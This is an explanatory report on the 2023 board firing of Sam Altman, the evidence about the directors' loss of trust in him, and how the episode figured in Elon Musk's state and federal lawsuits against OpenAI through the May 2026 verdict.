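In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an investigation whose reporters had read Sutskever's memos. It describes "some seventy pages" of Slack messages and personnel documents with explanatory text, some of it photographed with a phone to avoid detection on company devices. The lawyers at the deposition spoke of 52 pages. Most likely, the lawyers were counting only the memo about Altman, while the reporters were describing all the material, including what concerned Brockman, though neither source confirms this.

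Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever accused Altman in the memos of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about internal safety protocols. They write that other directors, including Toner and McCauley, took the memos as confirmation of what they already believed. Sutskever's doubts had grown as he became convinced that OpenAI was getting close to AGI. He told another director that he did not see Altman as the person who should have "his finger on the button".

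Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) also mentions memos in which Amodei, another senior researcher, made complaints like Sutskever's, though he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Altman gave the magazine more than a dozen interviews. People on a tense call after the firing recalled that the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." One director understood him to mean that he lied to people and was not going to stop. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember the exchange and might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. He attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career.

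Farrow and Marantz also give a reason for caution about the WilmerHale review. While negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella a proposal under which Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would form the board "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified in a deposition that when the old board considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Altman had helped choose who would oversee the investigation into him, though the text message doesn't show that Taylor influenced the lawyers.

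Murati was the most important witness on the reasons, because so much of the memo rested on her. She told the magazine that everything she had shared with the board was accurate and that she stood behind it. In video testimony shown to the jury at the trial that spring, she said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. She also testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip a safety board, apparently the episode in Sutskever's memo. Her testimony made the charge considerably stronger, because she had been in the conversation and Sutskever had only heard about it. She too had an interest, because she had left OpenAI and founded her own AI company.

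Sutskever told the court that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, which matches his deposition. When Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman, they used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### A discovery or a loss of trust

The answer to "What did Ilya see?" is, by Sutskever's own testimony, mostly screenshots from Murati. None of the memo sections that the lawyers discussed in the published testimony concerns a scientific discovery. The timing also counts against Q*, because Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal since at least the autumn of 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's launch and a year before the supposed letter. What changed in 2023 was that he could get a majority. Musk guessed that something had scared Sutskever, and a director who received the memos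 told Farrow and Marantz that "he was terrified". But the director was recalling how secretly Sutskever had sent them, so Sutskever seems to have been afraid that Altman would find out.

The Q* report could still be partly true. Researchers may have been worried about the project, and some may have written a letter. Reuters never presented the letter as the only cause. But if a discovery had been the main reason, Toner would have misled the public twice, WilmerHale would have missed or hidden it, and Sutskever would have built a long case about something else.

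Altman's allies have offered another explanation. Chris Lehane, who advised him during the crisis, has insisted that the firing was a coup by "effective altruists", members of a movement devoted to doing the most good, many of whom fear that AI could destroy humanity. Toner had been active in the movement, and McCauley had ties to it. Toner also told executives that letting the company collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". Eddy's questions at the deposition brought out that Toner had seemed the most supportive director of a merger with Anthropic. But the merger talks began the day after the firing and ended very quickly, and Sutskever, whose vote was essential, was "very unhappy" about them. He had also disagreed with Toner's remark about the mission. These beliefs may help explain why the directors held out so long against the staff, but not why Sutskever and Murati had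 been collecting evidence about Altman's honesty.

The remaining explanation, that the directors had lost trust in Altman, has by far the best support. People who disagree about nearly everything else accept it, including Toner, Sutskever and the board that reinstated him. It is harder to say whether the directors were right to distrust him. They acted on a file that came largely from one executive, without checking it or hearing Altman's side, and WilmerHale did not think his conduct required dismissal. But that executive has since repeated her central complaint under oath.

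The board's loss of trust in Altman was connected to safety, though the early denials often treated the two as separate. The directors could not test models themselves, so they relied on managers, of whom Altman was the most senior, to tell them whether a model had been through its safety review. Murati testified that Altman misreported the lawyers' view of the safety board. If he did, he lied about a procedure, and that mattered even if GPT-4 Turbo was not dangerous, because the directors would have had to rely on his word about a later model that was. Sutskever had more reason than most to be concerned, because he thought dangerous models were coming soon.

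## How the firing entered Musk's lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February 2024, three months after he asked on stage whether its change from a charity into a company was legal. He dropped that suit in June, started a larger one in federal court in August, and lost it in May 2026. In both suits, Musk mainly argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a nonprofit and built a business with them. He used the firing as supporting evidence, at first mostly to argue that OpenAI had already built AGI, and later mostly to argue that Altman was dishonest.

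### The state suit

Musk filed the first suit in San Francisco Superior Court against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's various companies. In the *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) he made five claims:

- OpenAI had broken a contract, which he called the "Founding Agreement", to develop AGI as a nonprofit for everybody's benefit and to publish its technology unless safety required otherwise.
- Even without a contract, he had given money because of OpenAI's promises, and it would be unjust to let OpenAI break them.
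- The defendants had a legal duty to use his gifts for the purpose he gave them for, and had not done so.
- They had raised donations under false pretences, which is an unfair business practice in California.
- They owed him an account of how they had spent the money.

Musk pieced the Founding Agreement together from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and from emails, and attached no signed contract. In one exchange from June 2015, Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology a foundation would own, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without publishing its design and then, in November, replaced most of its board.

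### Microsoft's licence and the power to declare AGI

The board's membership mattered to the case because the nonprofit's board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI's website defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier language model, but the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. A majority of the directors could therefore deny Microsoft OpenAI's most valuable future models by declaring them to be AGI. Microsoft had promised OpenAI billions but had no vote on the board.

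Musk argued that OpenAI had already built AGI. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam and 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers, and Microsoft researchers had written that it could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, but only OpenAI's board could decide whether it was.

Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft then got rid of the directors who could have found that OpenAI had reached AGI, in what he called a "Board coup" in November 2023. Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion, and it could have crippled OpenAI by withdrawing its cloud computing. A lawyer for OpenAI had told Toner that the directors might face claims from investors if the company collapsed, which she considered an attempt to intimidate her. He alleged that Altman then "hand-picked" new directors,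 with Microsoft's blessing, who knew little about AI and were "ill equipped by design" to decide independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft also got an observer's seat. Musk compared AGI to "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away, and predicted that the new board would keep putting off the finding.

Musk was partly right. Microsoft did have that leverage, and Altman's text message to Nadella, which later became public, shows that Altman had proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo for the new board. But Musk left out the letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and without it the directors might well have held out. He also never explained why the old board had not declared GPT-4 to be AGI. The directors whose expertise and independence he praised had the power to do so throughout the eight months between the model's release and the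 firing.

### From a guess to an allegation

At the DealBook Summit, Musk had said his "guess" was that OpenAI fired Altman over a dangerous discovery. In the complaint he alleged, "on information and belief", that the firing was "due in part to OpenAI's breakthrough in realizing AGI". Lawyers use "on information and belief" for things a client believes but does not know at first hand. Musk supported the allegation with news reports, chiefly the Reuters story about Q*. He admitted that it was unclear what Q* was but wrote that it had an even stronger claim than GPT-4 to be AGI.

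By then, Shear and Toner had both publicly denied that a quarrel over AI safety led to the firing, but Musk mentioned neither denial. A few pages later he wrote that the public was "still in the dark" about what the board's review had found. That was fair, and *Sam Altman is 'perverting' OpenAI's mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024) also noted that the reasons for the firing had not fully come out. But Musk was telling the court both that outsiders did not know the reason and that he believed he knew part of it. American courts allow this kind of opening claim because plaintiffs can look for evidence later. His allegation shows what he hoped to prove, but it shouldn't count as new evidence about the firing.

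In November 2023 Musk had treated the supposed discovery as a possible danger that the public needed to hear about. In the complaint he used it mainly to argue that Microsoft should lose its rights. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, and that Q* or other OpenAI models in development were too, so that Microsoft's licence would not cover them.

A ruling that GPT-4 or Q* was artificial general intelligence would have been hard to get. OpenAI's own test was whether a system could do most economically valuable work, and a model can do well in exams without being able to do that. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", the Microsoft paper that Musk quoted, had called GPT-4 "incomplete", and nobody outside OpenAI had examined Q*.

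Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the court the suit was "frivolous" and "incoherent" and its allegations were fictitious. OpenAI also published the old emails about Musk's bid for control. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 without giving a reason, according to 6abc's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. No judge had ruled on whether GPT-4 or Q* was AGI, or on why the board had fired Altman.

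### The federal suit

On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, in the federal court for Northern California. The new complaint was almost twice as long as the one in his state suit and contained 15 claims, including fraud and racketeering. Musk had said in the state suit that OpenAI broke its promises in 2023, but in the federal *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) he alleged that Altman had never meant to keep them and had deceived him from the start, in what he called a "long con".

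Musk gave the firing its own section, headed "Defendants Seize then Neuter OpenAI, Inc.'s Board". Most of the story was the same, although he now called the new directors "underqualified and compliant allies" and put Microsoft's promised investment at $13 billion. The important change was in the reason he gave for the firing. He now began with reports that Altman had "explicitly lied to the Board" and had withheld information about his outside business interests. The AGI breakthrough came second, and he no longer alleged it on his own belief, writing instead that "news reports further suggest" it was part of the reason, along with Altman's preference for profit over safety.

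Musk did not explain the change, but Toner was probably a major reason for it. She had given her fuller account in May 2024, between the two suits, and Musk's wording is very close to hers. Her account also suited a fraud case much better than Q* did. If Altman had lied to his directors, he might also have lied to a donor, whereas a laboratory breakthrough was no evidence that anybody had deceived Musk in 2015.

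Musk had also collected evidence from people who left OpenAI after the firing. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Carroll Wainwright, a safety researcher, left because he worried that the board would be unable to control the for-profit company. These complaints are good evidence that some of OpenAI's safety staff distrusted the company by 2024, but only weak evidence of what four directors were thinking in November 2023.

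Musk still argued that the board would never declare AGI, and pointed out that it had not done so. But he also had to report that Microsoft had given up its observer's seat in July under pressure from competition regulators, so he could no longer cite the seat as a sign of Microsoft's control.

### Amendments, a countersuit and a brief from former staff

Musk rewrote the complaint twice. In November 2024 he filed a version with 26 claims, joined by Shivon Zilis and his AI company, xAI, as plaintiffs. Zilis, the go-between of 2017, had since served on OpenAI's board and had children with Musk. xAI competed openly with OpenAI. The *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) dropped Zilis as a plaintiff and cut the number of claims to 21. One alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had taken property given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else.

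OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) first reminded the court that Musk had once pledged $1 billion to the nonprofit, then accused him of using bad-faith tactics to slow OpenAI down for his own benefit. People had suspected him of the same motive in 2023, when he demanded to know why OpenAI had fired Altman. California's attorney general declined that month to join Musk's suit.

In the same week, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit an amicus brief, a document in which people outside a case offer the court their views. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed it for them. They argued that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company.

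The brief carried far more weight than the anonymous letter Musk had passed on in November 2023, because its authors gave their names and put their complaints before a judge. It also added an accusation of dishonesty from people other than Sutskever, Murati and Toner. But the accusation concerned what Altman had told employees about their exit agreements, so it could make the directors' complaint more believable but could not confirm what he had told the board.

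On 1 May 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. She let him proceed with claims of fraud and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness should be given back.

### Questions under oath

A lawsuit let Musk compel testimony, which he could not do on X. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath in depositions, and a court can order unwilling witnesses to attend. In October 2025 Sutskever, who Musk had said at DealBook "doesn't want to talk to anyone", had to answer questions from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. McCauley, who had not publicly answered Musk in 2023 either, also gave a deposition.

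Musk's lawyer, Molo, was trying to win a case about a charity's money, so he had good reason to ask about Altman's honesty and much less reason to ask what OpenAI's researchers had been working on. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, wanted to discredit Sutskever's memo. Neither lawyer had much reason to ask whether an AI system had frightened Sutskever.

### The trial

Three weeks before the trial, Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation if he won, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). In the filing quoted in Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026), he asked specifically for an order removing Altman as a director of the nonprofit. The old board had tried and failed to remove Altman in November 2023,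 when Musk said only that he had "mixed feelings" about him.

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk also wanted $150 billion in damages, which would go to a charitable trust. The Decoder (2026) put the amount at $134 billion.

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, and Musk testified from 28 to 30 April. That week Molo asked what another of his witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, would be allowed to discuss. Russell has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk, the risk that AI could destroy humanity, was outside the scope of the trial. She also cut Musk short when he talked about AI and doomsday.

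The ruling followed from the claims, because whether OpenAI had misused a charity's property did not depend on how dangerous its products were. But it also meant that the trial could not resolve Musk's 2023 question of whether OpenAI was doing something dangerous.

The jury therefore heard about the firing mainly as evidence of Altman's character. Testimony that former colleagues distrusted Altman could help Musk, because the two men remembered OpenAI's founding very differently and the jury might have to choose whom to believe. OpenAI's lawyers mainly argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company needed its new structure to compete with Google DeepMind, as The Decoder reported. They also argued that he had sued too late. The jury could accept these arguments without concluding that the directors had been wrong about Altman.

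There is no sign that either side showed the jury Musk's November 2023 posts or private messages about the firing. The private messages made public through the case include one from February 2023 in which Altman asked Zilis whether he should praise Musk in public. OpenAI's lawyers needed much earlier posts and emails from Musk, which could show how long he had known about OpenAI's commercial plans.

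### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury deliberated for less than two hours. All nine jurors agreed that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, according to Michigan Public (2026). Their finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that she dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust also failed as a result.

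devtake, a technology site, gives three cut-off dates for the three claims: 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. They fit the two- and three-year limits that The Ringer (2026) describes. The first and the last fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal suit. The November date falls three years before he first amended it, so it probably applied to Microsoft, which he had not sued in the original complaint. The legal analysis *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* also gives 5 August 2021, and explains that OpenAI had to prove that the harm Musk complained of had happened before then.

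Musk tried to get round these dates by describing three phases in which he slowly realised what OpenAI was becoming, the third starting around 2022. The Ringer thought this made little impression on the jury, because his tweets and emails, and the term sheets for OpenAI's investors, suggested he had held the same view years earlier.

Altman's firing came more than a year after the latest of the three dates, so it could not help Musk on the question that decided the case, which was about what had happened by 2021 or 2022. A claim about only the replacement of the board would have been in time. But Musk was suing over what OpenAI had done with a charity's assets, and most of that had happened much earlier.

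Both sides had agreed on a verdict form whose first question was whether Musk had sued in time. The jurors found that he had not, so they never ruled on his allegations. They did not decide whether Altman had misled the board, whether the directors had been right to fire him or whether Microsoft had captured the new board. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that Altman was honest or support Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

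Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. His best argument may be that the time limit for suing should have started later. As of early December 2026, no report had emerged that he had filed the appeal or that any court had changed the verdict.
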